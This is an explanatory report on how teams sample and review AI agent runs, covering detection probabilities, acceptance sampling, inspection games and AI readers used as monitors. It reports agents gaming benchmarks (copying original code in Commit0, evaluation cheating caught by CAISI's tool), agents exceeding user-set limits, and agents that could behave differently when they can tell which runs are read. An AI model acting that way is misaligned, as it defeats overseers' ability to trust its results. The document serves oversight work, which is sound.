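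The team also doesn't know what share of the faulty runs the search found. If the collection contains 80 faulty runs, the search found 75% of them. If it contains 600, the search found 10%. The audit looks the same in both cases, and reading the 200 runs more carefully would not help the team tell them apart. The team would have to read a random sample of the other 9,800.

A random sample removes the bias in choosing runs, but not the reader's own errors. With prevalence p, a hit rate H and a false alarm rate F, the share of runs that a reader flags is

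flagged = p × H + (1 − p) × F

which gives

p = (flagged − F) / (H − F)

The reader in the report's first example caught 40% of faulty runs and flagged 10% of sound ones. When 5% of runs are faulty, that reader flags 11.5% of all runs, more than twice the true prevalence. The formula recovers the 5%, but its estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate, F. If the team believed F was 8%, it would estimate a prevalence of 11%, and at 11% it would estimate less than 2%.

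Checking every flag until it is clearly right or wrong removes most of this problem. The confirmed faults would then make up 2% of the runs, and dividing by the 40% hit rate gives 5% again. The team still needs to know the hit rate, which it can measure with seeded faults, but these may be easier to spot than natural ones. METR notes that the prompted misbehaviour in MALT is often obvious, so a hit rate measured on such cases would probably be too high.

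None of this matters much when one case is enough to act on. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of searching for runs in which a coding agent deleted a database. Such events are rare and easy to confirm, so the search should flag every possible case and let people discard the false alarms. But a team that wants to say its new agent misbehaves less than the old one needs rates, and it must choose and read both sets of runs in the same way. If its readers have meanwhile learned to recognise more kinds of fault, the new agent may look worse even if it is better.

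## How many runs to read, which ones, and when

When a team reads a sample of runs and finds nothing wrong, the agent may be working well, or the team may have read too few runs to find out. Simple probability shows how much a given number of readings can reveal, which helps the team decide how to spend a fixed number of hours.

### The chance of catching a fault

Let p be the prevalence of one kind of fault, s the reader's hit rate for it, and n the number of runs the reader picks at random. A reading catches the fault only if the run has it and the reader notices, which has probability ps. All n readings fail to catch it with probability (1 − ps)^n, so the chance of at least one catch is

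1 − (1 − ps)^n

Suppose a reader notices a fault in half of the runs that have it, and reads 100 runs. The chance of catching the fault at least once is 63% if 2% of runs have it, but only 5% if 0.1% do. To reach 63% for the rarer fault, the reader would have to read 2,000 runs, which would take 200 hours at six minutes each.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses the same calculation for audits that question AI researchers about work that AI did for them, and assumes that the auditors recognise every failure. The table shows how many random readings give a 90% chance of at least one catch. The first three figures for a reader who never misses come from that paper, and the rest follow from the formula.

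| Share of runs with the fault | Reader who never misses | Reader who catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 18 |
| 10% | 22 | 45 |
| 5% | 45 | 91 |
| 2% | 114 | 230 |

The formula assumes that misses are independent, but some happen because the reader lacks knowledge, as with the unsafe password algorithm in the code-review experiment. Suppose a reader has a 50% chance of knowing about a fault, always notices it if they know about it, and never notices it otherwise. Then one person who reads 100 runs has a 43% chance of catching a fault that appears in 2% of runs, and reading more runs can't raise that chance above 50%. Adding a second reader with a different background would help more.

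The size of the collection hardly affects how many runs to read unless the collection is small. APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables* gives a formula for how many animals to test to find a disease, accounting for both missed cases and population size. If 2% of 10,000 runs have a fault and a reader notices it in half of the faulty runs they read, the formula gives 296 readings for a 95% chance of catching it at least once, compared with 299 from the simpler formula. But if a batch has 200 runs and four are faulty, even reading all 200 gives only a 94% chance, because the reader could miss all four.

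### What finding nothing tells a team

The same formula gives an upper bound on prevalence when a reader finds no faults. If prevalence were high enough, a reader would catch nothing less than 5% of the time, so finding nothing is good evidence that prevalence is lower than that. The borderline case is (1 − ps)^n = 0.05. When ps is small, the left side is close to e^(−nps), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so nps is about 3 and the bound is

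p ≈ 3 / (ns)

If a reader who never misses a particular fault finds it in none of 100 random runs, they can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of all runs have it. This is known as the rule of three. If the reader catches the fault only half the time, the bound doubles to about 6%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise decide that an operation is safe because none of their patients has had a complication.

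*AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes an AI system that keeps a meta-analysis up to date. A checking agent examined the data that other agents had extracted from 30 randomly chosen papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. By the rule of three, up to 10% of papers could still contain such an error, or 20% if the checking agent notices only half of the flawed papers. The developers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which the paper reasonably calls a sanity check.

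These formulas count only real faults, so somebody has to confirm each flag. Epitools, a set of calculators for animal-disease surveys, makes the same simplification by assuming that tests never raise false alarms. *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* (Green, 2025) provides a calculator for tests that can both miss cases and raise false alarms. For agent runs, investigating the flags is usually simpler.

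An upper bound can mislead a team that treats it as the likely rate. Suppose readers confirmed two faults in 1,000 runs of an old agent and none in 100 runs of a new one. With a 50% hit rate, the estimate for the old agent is 0.4% and the upper bound for the new one is 6%. A team that compared those numbers would reject the new agent only because it had read fewer of its runs. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious bounds can lead to bad choices in decisions like this one. They recommend starting with an estimate based on everything the team already knows, such as how earlier versions performed, and updating it with the new readings.

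### Acceptance sampling

The US military faced a similar problem during the Second World War. It could not test every bullet, because testing them all would have left none to ship. It used acceptance sampling, in which an inspector tests a random sample from each batch, or "lot", and accepts or rejects the whole lot. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* stresses that the purpose is to decide whether to accept the lot, not to estimate its quality.

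A sampling plan has two numbers, the sample size and the largest number of faulty items the inspector will tolerate in the sample. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, describes a scheme that alternates between two plans. Under normal inspection, the inspector checks 20 items and accepts the lot if at most one is faulty. After a rejected lot, the inspector switches to tightened inspection, which allows no faulty items in the 20, and returns to normal after an accepted lot. The chapter's formulas give these chances of acceptance:

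| Share of items that are faulty | Normal plan only | Tightened plan only | Switching between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 67% | 92% |
| 8% | 52% | 19% | 28% |

Switching between the normal and tightened plans accepts almost as many good lots as the normal plan and rejects almost as many bad ones as the tightened plan, without a larger sample. But this assumes that inspectors catch every fault. If a reader caught only half of the faulty runs, a lot with 8% faulty runs would appear to have 4%, and the switching scheme would accept 70% of such lots instead of 28%. A team that borrows a factory plan therefore has to adjust it for the share of faulty runs its readers catch.

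ISO's standard *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) changes the level of inspection more gradually. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, inspection tightens when two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail, and returns to normal after five lots in a row pass. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, sampling stops. Inspection relaxes only after a long good record, which under the strictest plans, those that allow at most one faulty item, means 15 accepted lots in a row. A single rejected lot then ends reduced inspection.

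These rules save considerable work when quality stays high. For a lot of 1,201 to 3,200 items and a quality limit of 1.5%, normal inspection samples 125 items and allows up to five faulty ones. Tightened inspection also samples 125 but allows up to three, while reduced inspection samples 50 and allows up to three. At six minutes each, reading 125 runs takes 12.5 hours and reading 50 takes five.

ISO says that the standard also suits records and administrative procedures, so agent runs are a plausible use for it. But ISO intends it for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process, and a new model, prompt or tool arguably creates a new process. A team that treats each week's runs as a lot and changes its agent every month would never reach 15 good lots in a row.

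A team also has to decide in advance what to do if it rejects a lot, since it can't return a week of agent runs to a supplier. It could hold back results that nobody has used yet, go back to the previous version of the agent, or add an automated check for the fault. Some factories require full inspection after a failure, but reading all 10,000 runs would take 1,000 hours.

### Which runs to read

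A simple random sample gives every run the same chance of being read, so it may miss a rare type of task. In stratified sampling, the team divides the runs into groups, such as task types, and decides how many to read from each. If the aim is to estimate the overall fault rate, the best reading rate for a group is proportional to √(m(1 − m)), where m is the share of its runs that the team expects to be faulty. This rule is called Neyman allocation. For groups with expected fault rates of 1%, 10% and 50%, the reading rates are in a ratio of about 1 to 3 to 5. A group that is almost entirely sound gets less reading because its results are easy to predict.

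Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, apply this rule to human checks of agent runs, but give every run a minimum chance of selection in case the team's expectations are wrong. In their simulations, sampling all runs at the same rate gave estimates with only about 8% more variance than the ideal allocation. A team that knows little about its agent can therefore start with a simple random sample without losing much precision.

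A team should record each run's chance of selection, whatever rule it uses to choose runs. *Harness-Bench* (2026) did this when it sampled 80 runs for each combination of model and agent software, aiming for 20 with full marks and 60 without. The sample deliberately over-represents failures, but it can still be used to estimate an overall rate if each run is weighted by the number of runs it represents.

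Targeted sampling aims to find faults rather than estimate a rate. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) had a language model summarise each action an agent took, and used software to show which kinds of action were unusually common in one group of runs. In three collections, a person following the software's suggested order would have to read 1, 3 and 4 actions before reaching the first known case of misbehaviour, compared with averages of 6, 29 and 91 in random order.

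The tool also led the researchers to a previously unreported fault in the coding benchmark Commit0, where agents had copied the original code from the project's history. After the organisers removed that history, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The researchers spent less than ten minutes reading for each discovery and opened at most 12 actions, so a brief look can be enough to find a fault if something points the reader to the right place. However, the method needs another group of runs for comparison, so it gives little help with a fault that all the groups share. A fault in a single run may not stand out either.

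Even good targeting leaves many faults outside the runs it selects. *EviSearch* (2026) used disagreement between two AI agents to choose which cells to check in tables of clinical-trial results. The selected 15.6% of cells contained 40% of the errors. Correcting them raised accuracy from 91.70% to 95.22%, while checking the same number of cells at random raised it to 93.00%, so targeting removed almost three times as many errors. It still missed the other 60%, and a team that read only the selected cells could not have estimated that share.

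This is the main reason to keep reading some runs at random. Random reading can also turn up behaviour nobody thought to search for. *CAVEAT* (2026) drew 200 runs of shopping agents at random, looked for recurring behaviours, and then tested them in controlled experiments. It did not treat how often a behaviour appeared in the 200 runs as evidence of its importance.

Teams should choose these runs with a random-number generator rather than ask the agents to pick them. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) tested agents that had to send about 0.5% or 1% of customer requests to human review at random. As its title suggests, agents that see similar inputs may not choose independently, so the sample could be far from random.

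### When the inspected party can respond

If whoever is responsible for the faults can respond to the chance of being checked, the fault rate depends on how much reviewers read, which the analysis so far has not allowed for. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game and have applied the idea to arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion.

Consider a contractor who runs agents for a client and could skip a required safety step. Skipping it saves the contractor 1 unit of money, but costs 9 units if the client finds out. If the chance of being caught is c, the average gain from skipping is

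(1 − c) × 1 − c × 9 = 1 − 10c

Skipping a step has a positive expected gain as long as c, the chance of being caught, is below 10%. If the client's reader notices half the skipped steps in the runs they read, they have to read more than 20% of the runs to make the expected gain negative. In general, the reading rate has to exceed g / (s(g + b)), where g is the gain from an uncaught skip, b is the loss from a caught one, and s is the share of skipped steps the reader notices in the runs they read.

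The client also chooses whether to read each run. Suppose reading a run takes 1 unit of effort, and catching a skipped step saves the client the equivalent of 100 units. If a reader catches a skipped step half the time, reading is worthwhile only if the contractor skips the step in more than 2% of runs. If neither side commits to anything in advance, then in equilibrium the contractor skips the step in 2% of runs and the client reads 20% of runs. At those rates, the contractor is indifferent between doing the step and skipping it, and the client is indifferent between reading a run and not reading it.

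A higher penalty therefore saves the client reading time without reducing violations. If the contractor's loss when caught rises from 9 units to 19, the client needs to read only 10% of the runs to keep the contractor indifferent, but the contractor still skips the step 2% of the time.

The client can do better by announcing a reading rate and committing to it. If the contractor believes that the client will read slightly more than 20% of the runs, the contractor's best response is never to skip the step. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this inspector leadership. The commitment must be credible, because the client will be tempted to stop reading once the contractor behaves well. In *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016), the inspected party obeys the rules only while the inspector has inspections left. A client with ten reading hours a week therefore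 shouldn't let the contractor know when it has used them up.

Unlike the contractor, an agent may have no way to respond to being checked. If its model is fixed and nothing in its instructions or surroundings tells it about the reading, more reading can't change its behaviour. The game applies to the agent if developers use readers' verdicts to train it, or if it can tell which runs people are likely to read. It also applies to the people who build, sell or supervise the agent, whatever the agent knows.

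*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies the training case with one model that solves problems and another that audits the answers. The researchers say a model has an "incentive" to do something only if training makes it more likely to do it, so the model doesn't have to think about rewards. Larger penalties again reduce the pressure to audit. When the researchers adjusted both models' rewards during training, made-up answers to programming problems fell by up to 52%. The auditor was a model that took part throughout training, so this is not evidence that occasional human reading would have the same effect.

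Having people read a small sample of runs is unlikely to deter violations unless the penalty is very large. If a team reads 1% of runs and notices half of the violations in them, the chance of being caught is 0.5%, and a violator still gains on average unless the loss from being caught is at least 199 times the gain. In an example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of 20 controls and detects 80% of the problems in them, so a given problem has a 32% chance of being found in one audit and a 69% chance over three. Most teams can't read 40% of their agents' runs, but they can watch the riskiest actions more closely and read random runs mainly to learn what is going wrong.

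### A plan for ten hours a week

Suppose a team's agents complete 10,000 runs a week and its staff have ten hours for reading. At six minutes a run, they can read 100. They could reasonably split these into 40 random runs, 40 that an automated signal has flagged, and 20 from types of task the agents recently started doing.

If readers again catch half of the faults, reading the 40 random runs gives the team a 33% chance of catching a fault that occurs in 2% of runs. After four weeks, the team has read 160 random runs and the chance is 80%. If it has still found nothing, the upper bound on prevalence is about 3.8%, down from 15% after the first week. For a fault in 0.1% of runs, the chance of catching it after four weeks is only 8%.

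Reading all 100 runs at random would raise the chance of catching the 2% fault in the first week from 33% to 63%. Whether reading flagged runs is worth giving up that increase depends on how likely they are to have the fault. Suppose the automated signals flag 400 runs, including 40 of the 200 runs with the fault. One in ten flagged runs then has the fault, and reading 40 of them gives an 87% chance of catching it. If the signals are unrelated to the fault, reading 40 flagged runs is no better than reading 40 random ones, and it is worse if flagged runs are less likely to have the fault.

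The new tasks get their own share of the reading because a random sample would include very few of them. If 500 of the 10,000 runs are of a new type, a random sample of 40 contains two of them on average. If a tenth of those 500 runs are faulty, reading two gives about a 10% chance of catching a fault, while reading 20 gives 64%.

The assumption that readers catch half of the faults is probably generous, because it is close to the 54% that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured under easier conditions than routine review. If readers catch only 20%, their chance of finding a fault that affects 2% of runs by reading the random runs is 15% after one week and 47% after four.

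The team should keep the three groups' results separate, because only the random runs give an estimate of how common faults are overall. If readers confirm a fault in one of the 40 random runs, the estimated rate is 2.5% before any correction for missed faults, but the 95% interval extends from less than 0.1% to 13%. One week of reading is therefore enough to find problems, but too little to measure how common they are.

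Teams also shouldn't check the running total every day and stop as soon as it seems convincing. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run. The interval contained the right answer at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A method designed for repeated checks succeeded in 99.5%, though its intervals were wider. A simple alternative is to decide in advance to draw conclusions only every four weeks.

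The ten hours don't include following up on flags. A reader with a 10% false alarm rate would flag about nine or ten sound runs among the 100. At 20 minutes each, checking those would take about three more hours.

### Many quick readings or a few long ones

If a team reads randomly chosen runs for a fixed total time, the number of rare faults it can expect to catch is proportional to the hit rate divided by the minutes per run. Spending longer on each run catches more of these faults only if the hit rate rises by a larger factor than the time per run. Going from six minutes to an hour, for example, would have to raise the hit rate more than tenfold.

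This is impossible if quick readers already catch half of the faults, but possible if they catch almost none. The table compares two ways of spending ten hours looking for a fault that occurs in 2% of runs. The hit rates are made up for illustration.

| Fault | 100 runs at six minutes | 10 runs at an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to notice (hit rates of 50% and 90%) | 63% chance of a catch | 17% |
| Needs careful tracing (hit rates of 2% and 60%) | 4% | 11% |

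Quick reading therefore suits false claims, missing sections and actions that plainly don't fit the request, while errors that only appear when someone follows the data through the code call for longer reading. Nobody has measured what share of faults reviewers catch in the same agent runs at different reading times, so a team can't look up when to switch from quick to long reading. Some evidence favours longer reading for certain faults, such as the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

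Each week, a team could replace ten of the 100 quick readings with an hour-long reading of one run, chosen at random from those a quick reader had accepted. One run a week is too few to estimate the hit rate, but over a few months these long readings could reveal kinds of fault that quick readers never notice. If quick readings keep finding the same problem, the team could shift more hours to long readings, because it would learn little from another example.

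### Timing and order

No experiment has compared schedules for reading agent runs. The table marks each recommendation as measured on agent runs, inferred from another field, or untested.

| Recommendation | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated signals to choose some of the runs | Measured | Targeted reading reached known misbehaviour sooner in three collections of agent actions |
| Split the readings 40, 40 and 20 | Untested | Arithmetic with assumed hit rates |
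| Read more at launch and after changes | Inferred | Factory inspectors treat each process separately |
| Stop after an hour or two | Inferred | Advice to factory inspectors |
| Mix the three groups of runs in one queue | Inferred | People miss more targets when targets are rare |
| Give a verdict before seeing the automated score | Inferred | People auditing other AI systems often accepted AI assessments |
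| Start at different points in the log | Untested | Reviewers caught more bugs in the first file of a code change |
| Have one person read most runs | Inferred | Probability, and overlapping misses in visual search |
| Add a few seeded faults | Inferred | Visual search experiments and airport screening |

Reading soon after a change limits the damage from a new fault. If a change introduces a fault in 2% of runs, the weekly plan's random readings take about three weeks on average to catch it, by which time about 600 runs have had the fault. If the team instead does four weeks' random reading in the first week after the change, it has an 80% chance of catching the fault within that week. This takes 16 hours that week, but the total reading time over four weeks stays the same. However, the team would miss faults that appear later, for instance when users start to make new kinds of request,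 so it should save a few random readings for the following weeks.

The evidence for short sessions is weaker than their popularity suggests, because support for the vigilance decrement (the decline in attention over time) comes mainly from watching tasks. Still, splitting ten hours of review across several days takes almost no extra effort and lets the team react to a serious fault before the end of the week.

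It matters whether readers see the automated score before or after they judge a run, because they may defer to it. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) studied 71 people who audited generative AI systems with and without help from AI agents. In the later stages, they frequently accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. Some of those assessments may have been right, so this doesn't prove that people deferred too much. But if a reader has already seen the score, the team can't tell whether their agreement adds any information. Readers can write down a first verdict, look at the score, and then use any remaining time on disagreements. For flagged runs, the team would also need to hide the flag at first, which will sometimes waste a minute or two that the reader could have spent on the right part of the log.

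Varying the starting point should stop the same part of every log from going unread. One reader might begin with the closing message, another with the first failed command, and a third at a random step. Moments that seem important may not be the best places to start. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared AI judges that saw evenly spaced screenshots with judges that saw screenshots from important actions, such as typing text or switching apps. Their verdicts differed on only 57 of 931 runs, and the judges that saw evenly spaced screenshots were right on 30 of those. A good starting point may help people more than it helps AI judges, since people can read much less of the log.

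Two readers usually find more faults by reading different runs than by reading the same ones. If a fault appears in 2% of runs and a reader notices it half the time, reading 100 runs once each gives a 63% chance of catching it at least once. If two people instead read the same 50 runs and their misses are independent, they catch 75% of the faults in those runs, but the chance of catching this fault at least once falls to 53%. It falls further if both readers tend to miss the same things.

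A second reader is more useful when the verdict on a particular run matters. In the mobile-agent study, two people agreed 88.4% of the time on whether an agent had succeeded, so about one verdict in nine depended on who gave it. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a collection of tasks for testing agents, required one senior reviewer or two junior ones in the first round, and at least two senior reviewers for each of the 100 tasks that reached the last round. A team could save second readings for runs that might lead it to withdraw an agent, and for a few random runs to see how often its readers disagree.

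The team can seed faults to estimate its own hit rate, on which all these calculations depend. Seeding five faults a week would add half an hour of reading a week. After three months, the team would have results for 65 seeded faults, enough to measure a hit rate of 50% to within about 12 percentage points. The hit rate for natural faults is probably lower than for seeded ones. Some of the seeded faults should be ones that the team's automated checks can't detect.

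## Using AI readers to extend human reading

A team that reads 100 of its agents' 10,000 weekly runs leaves 99% unread, and agents' output is growing faster than the time people have to check it. Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. In early 2024, code changes that someone had reviewed received about four human comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for changes with traces of AI use and to 46% for other changes.

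Larger changes explain more of the decline in comments per line than fewer comments per change do. Dividing the published counts gives about 1.45 comments per reviewed change in early 2024 and about 1.1 in June 2026, when the figure was the same for changes with and without traces of AI. Over that period, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600 without traces of AI and 770 with them. Some of the extra lines are in generated files that nobody needs to read, and a careful reviewer who has no objection leaves no comment, so these figures don't show that reviewers read half as carefully as before.

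The share of changes that get any human review has fallen less. It stayed near 80% for changes without traces of AI, but fell from about half to 20% for accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a quarter. Bodkin and colleagues describe these accounts as using automation tools, but they selected them by volume alone and did not check whether AI wrote the code. In repositories active throughout the study, people reviewed 42% to 53% of these accounts' changes in spring 2026, about the same as in early 2024. Much of the overall fall therefore comes from a change in the mix of repositories.

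A reviewer who works the same way as in 2024 now has far more code to cover. AI readers can read all of it, so many organisations use them to choose which parts people should review.

### Building an AI reader into review

The process usually goes like this:

1. People read some runs themselves and describe what they want to find.
2. The AI reader goes through every run and flags or groups them.
3. People read a selection, including some runs that the AI reader did not flag.
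4. They use their verdicts to correct the AI reader's instructions, and run it again.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, show why the early reading matters. They first looked for runs in which an agent refused its task by searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". When they read the runs, they found that models refuse in many other ways, so they replaced the word search with an AI reader and four defined categories, ranging from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. In early trials, the AI reader sometimes carried on with the agent's task instead of grading the run, until they clarified its instructions.

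CAISI's tool for finding cheating uses three AI readers. Each reader gets the full transcript, the original grade, the intended solution, and a list of known kinds of cheating with examples of what does and doesn't count. For each kind it finds, the reader returns a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages. The reported results count a run as cheating if the average confidence is at least 5. A person can use the message numbers to go straight to the right part of the log.

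According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, staff first told AI readers to flag too much, for example every internet search, and then discarded the false alarms. Staff saved their verdicts to test later versions of the AI readers, and used disagreements between the readers to find unclear rules.

Some false alarms came from the agents' instructions. CAISI had told agents to use only the information and files it gave them, but its staff thought it reasonable for agents to download the source code of the software under test. Correcting such rules reduced the false alarms.

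CAISI's list also has an "other" category for cheating that nobody foresaw. Without such a category, an AI reader with a list is a structured check, and people have to notice new kinds of fault and add them to the list.

### Grouping steps across runs

An AI reader that judges each run separately can miss a problem that only stands out across many runs. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a company's system for finding such problems. The system converts the text of every step into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that steps with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups similar steps together. A language model names each group after reading only a small sample. People can also search the full text.

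One group contained searches in which a faulty tool had reported no matches for valid search patterns. The agents then tried something else and often finished the task anyway. A person who read one of these runs would have seen an ordinary failed search and had no reason to doubt it. Other groups showed that agents were investigating things outside the limits a user had set, and that a single revoked credential was causing many unrelated runs to fail.

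These cases are anecdotes from the system's users, and Dar doesn't report how many problems the groups failed to reveal. A fault that appears in only one run is unlikely to form a group. The groups may also reflect the subject of the work rather than the agent's mistakes. In a test on security tasks, one set of groups separated database code from web forms, which reveals little about whether the agent handled either well.

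### The argument against human annotation

Podivilov and colleagues, who built the AgentLens benchmark to test coding agents, doubt that human verdicts on long runs should be the standard for judging AI readers. Their annotators had to read a long run and apply a rubric of several pages, which the researchers call "exhausting and error-prone". In small, informal trials, an AI judge seemed to them to agree with the annotators at least as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

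A mediocre AI judge could also give that impression. Suppose two annotators each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They would agree with each other on 68% of the questions. An AI judge that is also right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, would agree with each of them at the same rate. Podivilov and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a formal study. Their complaint also applies more to filling in long rubrics than to quick holistic inspection.

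The written reviews that AgentLens produces are more persuasive than the agreement claim. The model Kimi K2.6 came last with 28 points out of 100, and 17 of 21 reviews of its tool use described the same formatting error in the commands it sent to its tools. The researchers traced the error to the service through which they ran the model. A person with only the score would have blamed the model. The reviews link to the relevant steps, so a reader could find the real cause in minutes.

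### How much AI readers find

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI readers can find the decisions a user would want to check. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three tests with 100 examples each.

In SpecGAP, researchers deleted about five requirements from a document describing a piece of software, then gave an AI reader the document and the code. The reader had to work out which important behaviours the document left open. One deleted requirement was a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which could reverse a ranking of models.

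In SilentSwap, the document is complete, but the code departs from it in five places. For example, a program that should count only exact matches might accept answers with a similar meaning. The existing tests still pass, so any departure a reader found would be one that a team relying on those tests had missed.

FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. Each record stops just before the objection, and the AI reader has to identify the decision that caused it. In one example, an agent's cleanup risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep. Of the three tests, FeedbackTrace is the closest to finding faults as defined here, because the objections came from real users. The records average about 54,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 40,000 words, which would take a person more than two and a half hours to read.

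The researchers tested eight models, first with the original material and then with a graph that sorted it into linked activities. Ordinary software built the graph, without a language model. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Test and measure | Median, original material | Median, with the graph | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: finds the missing requirements without inventing others | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
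| SilentSwap: explains correctly what changed | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace: identifies the decision the user objected to | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| FeedbackTrace: cites at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The last row is the easiest to interpret because it is a share of sessions. Even the best models cited none of the right evidence in 39 of the 100 sessions, so a person who read only the cited passages would have seen none of it.

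The SilentSwap scores varied widely between models, which the medians don't show. Four of the eight models scored below 0.3 and the other four scored about 0.6 or more, so the choice of model affects the score far more than the graph does.

AI readers also did worse on longer records, where people most need help. For three of the models, the average share of sessions with correct evidence fell from 67% for the shortest third of the records to 42% for the longest third. Using the graph raised the share for the longest third to 53%.

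These scores probably understate what a team could achieve today. The test did not include any of the GPT-6 models, and an AI reader would get no credit for finding a different, equally real problem in a FeedbackTrace session. But the test contains only faults that users noticed, which may be easier to find. In addition, language models graded the answers in the first three rows, and one of the two graders was an earlier version of GLM-5.3, the model with the best score for identifying the user's objection.

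### AI reviewers that accept wrong code

In November 2026, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* reported how three Claude 5.5 models reviewed the 90 Django changes mentioned earlier. All 90 changes had passed their original tests, but stronger tests and the researchers' checks showed that 55 were wrong. The models could run the code and write tests, and each reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers.

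| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort | Correct changes rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 2 of 35 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3 of 35 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 4 of 35 |

With higher effort, Opus caught more wrong changes without rejecting more correct ones, and its discriminability (d′) rose from about 1.1 to 1.7.

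About 17% of Django changes that pass the original tests fail stronger tests. If a team let Opus review such changes at high effort, about 9% of those it accepted would still be wrong. That is a useful improvement for about 12 cents per review, but it still leaves plenty of errors for people to find.

True performance may be better than this. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, an AI coder judged that the original request did not clearly require what the stronger test checked, so some of the apparent misses may have been correct decisions.

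At low effort, the AI reviewer, Opus, accepted 18 changes without any recorded reasoning, and 6 of them (33%) were wrong. Of the 52 it accepted after some reasoning, 31 (60%) were wrong, apparently because it skipped the reasoning on easier cases. Assigning people to read the acceptances with the least reasoning would therefore have sent them to the changes less likely to be wrong. A team should check which signals predict its AI reader's misses before it uses them to choose what people read.

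### Blind spots that models share

Having the same AI reader review a change again is unlikely to help much. When Opus reviewed 20 of the Django changes a second time at high effort, it repeated its first verdict on each of them.

A different model is a better choice, but its mistakes won't be independent either. Dar had four models from three companies judge 2,737 warnings from software that searches code for security flaws. All four were wrong about 574 of the warnings. If each had made mistakes independently at its own rate, they would all have been wrong about only 120.

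Almost half of those shared mistakes came from a single repository, where the code that the models called vulnerable did look unsafe, so they may have been right about some of it. But without that repository, all four models were still wrong about 309 warnings, compared with about 65 expected by chance.

Several AI readers may miss the same errors because some cases are harder than others, as with the software checks that Littlewood and colleagues modelled. Whatever the cause, agreement among the readers is weaker evidence than it seems.

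The danger is probably greatest when the agent and the AI reader use the same model. In the aquarium task described earlier, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Another copy of the model might well make the same assumption and accept the answer, while a person who knows where the family lives would notice the error immediately.

AI judges also tend to prefer work by related models. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judge the same comparisons between agents built on those two models. In 18% of the comparisons, each judge preferred its own family's agent, while in 5% each preferred the other's. The bias was strongest in judgments of how pleasant the agent was to work with and weakest in judgments of avoidable mistakes. A team can reduce this bias by choosing an AI reader from a different family than its agent, although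 the security test shows that the two models may still share many mistakes.

### When people defer to the AI reader

A person can defer to an AI reader by confirming a false alarm, or by trusting a run because the AI reader didn't flag it. The second is harder to notice because nobody reads the run, so there is no human decision to check.

Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding an AI reader's verdicts from the people who judge the same runs to check its accuracy. The mixed queue with hidden flags suggested earlier would do this. A team could also test whether reviewers defer to the AI reader by attaching false flags to a few runs known to be sound. If reviewers confirm many of these, their confirmations on other runs are weak evidence that those flags are correct. Reviewers should know in advance that some flags will be false, as airport screeners know that some of the threats on their screens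 are fictitious.

A flag's explanation can help people decide which flags to check first. In Dar's security test, the agents called 1,546 warnings real vulnerabilities. Another model sorted these warnings by whether the agent had shown how an attacker could reach the code. Of the warnings for which the agent had shown this, 18% were real, twice the 9% rate for the rest, but most were still false alarms.

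### Estimating what the AI reader misses

As with a keyword search, a team has to read some unflagged runs to estimate how many faults the AI reader misses. Suppose an AI reader flags 300 of 10,000 runs, and people confirm a fault in 120 of them. They then read a random sample of 300 from the other 9,700 runs and find a fault in three, or 1%.

Scaling up, the unflagged runs contain about 97 faulty ones. The AI reader's hit rate is therefore about

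120 / (120 + 97) = 55%

The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only three faults. The 95% interval for the share of faulty runs among the unflagged ones is about 0.2% to 2.9%, which puts the AI reader's hit rate between 30% and 86%. The 600 readings would take 60 hours at six minutes each, so a team with ten hours a week would need six weeks.

When people miss faults, the AI reader looks better than it is. If they notice only half of the faults in unflagged runs, the three they found imply that the AI reader missed about 194 faults, not 97, and its hit rate falls to 38%. This assumes that people confirm every genuine fault in the flagged runs, which is more plausible because the flag shows them where to look. The estimate excludes faults that neither people nor the AI reader can recognise, however many runs they read.

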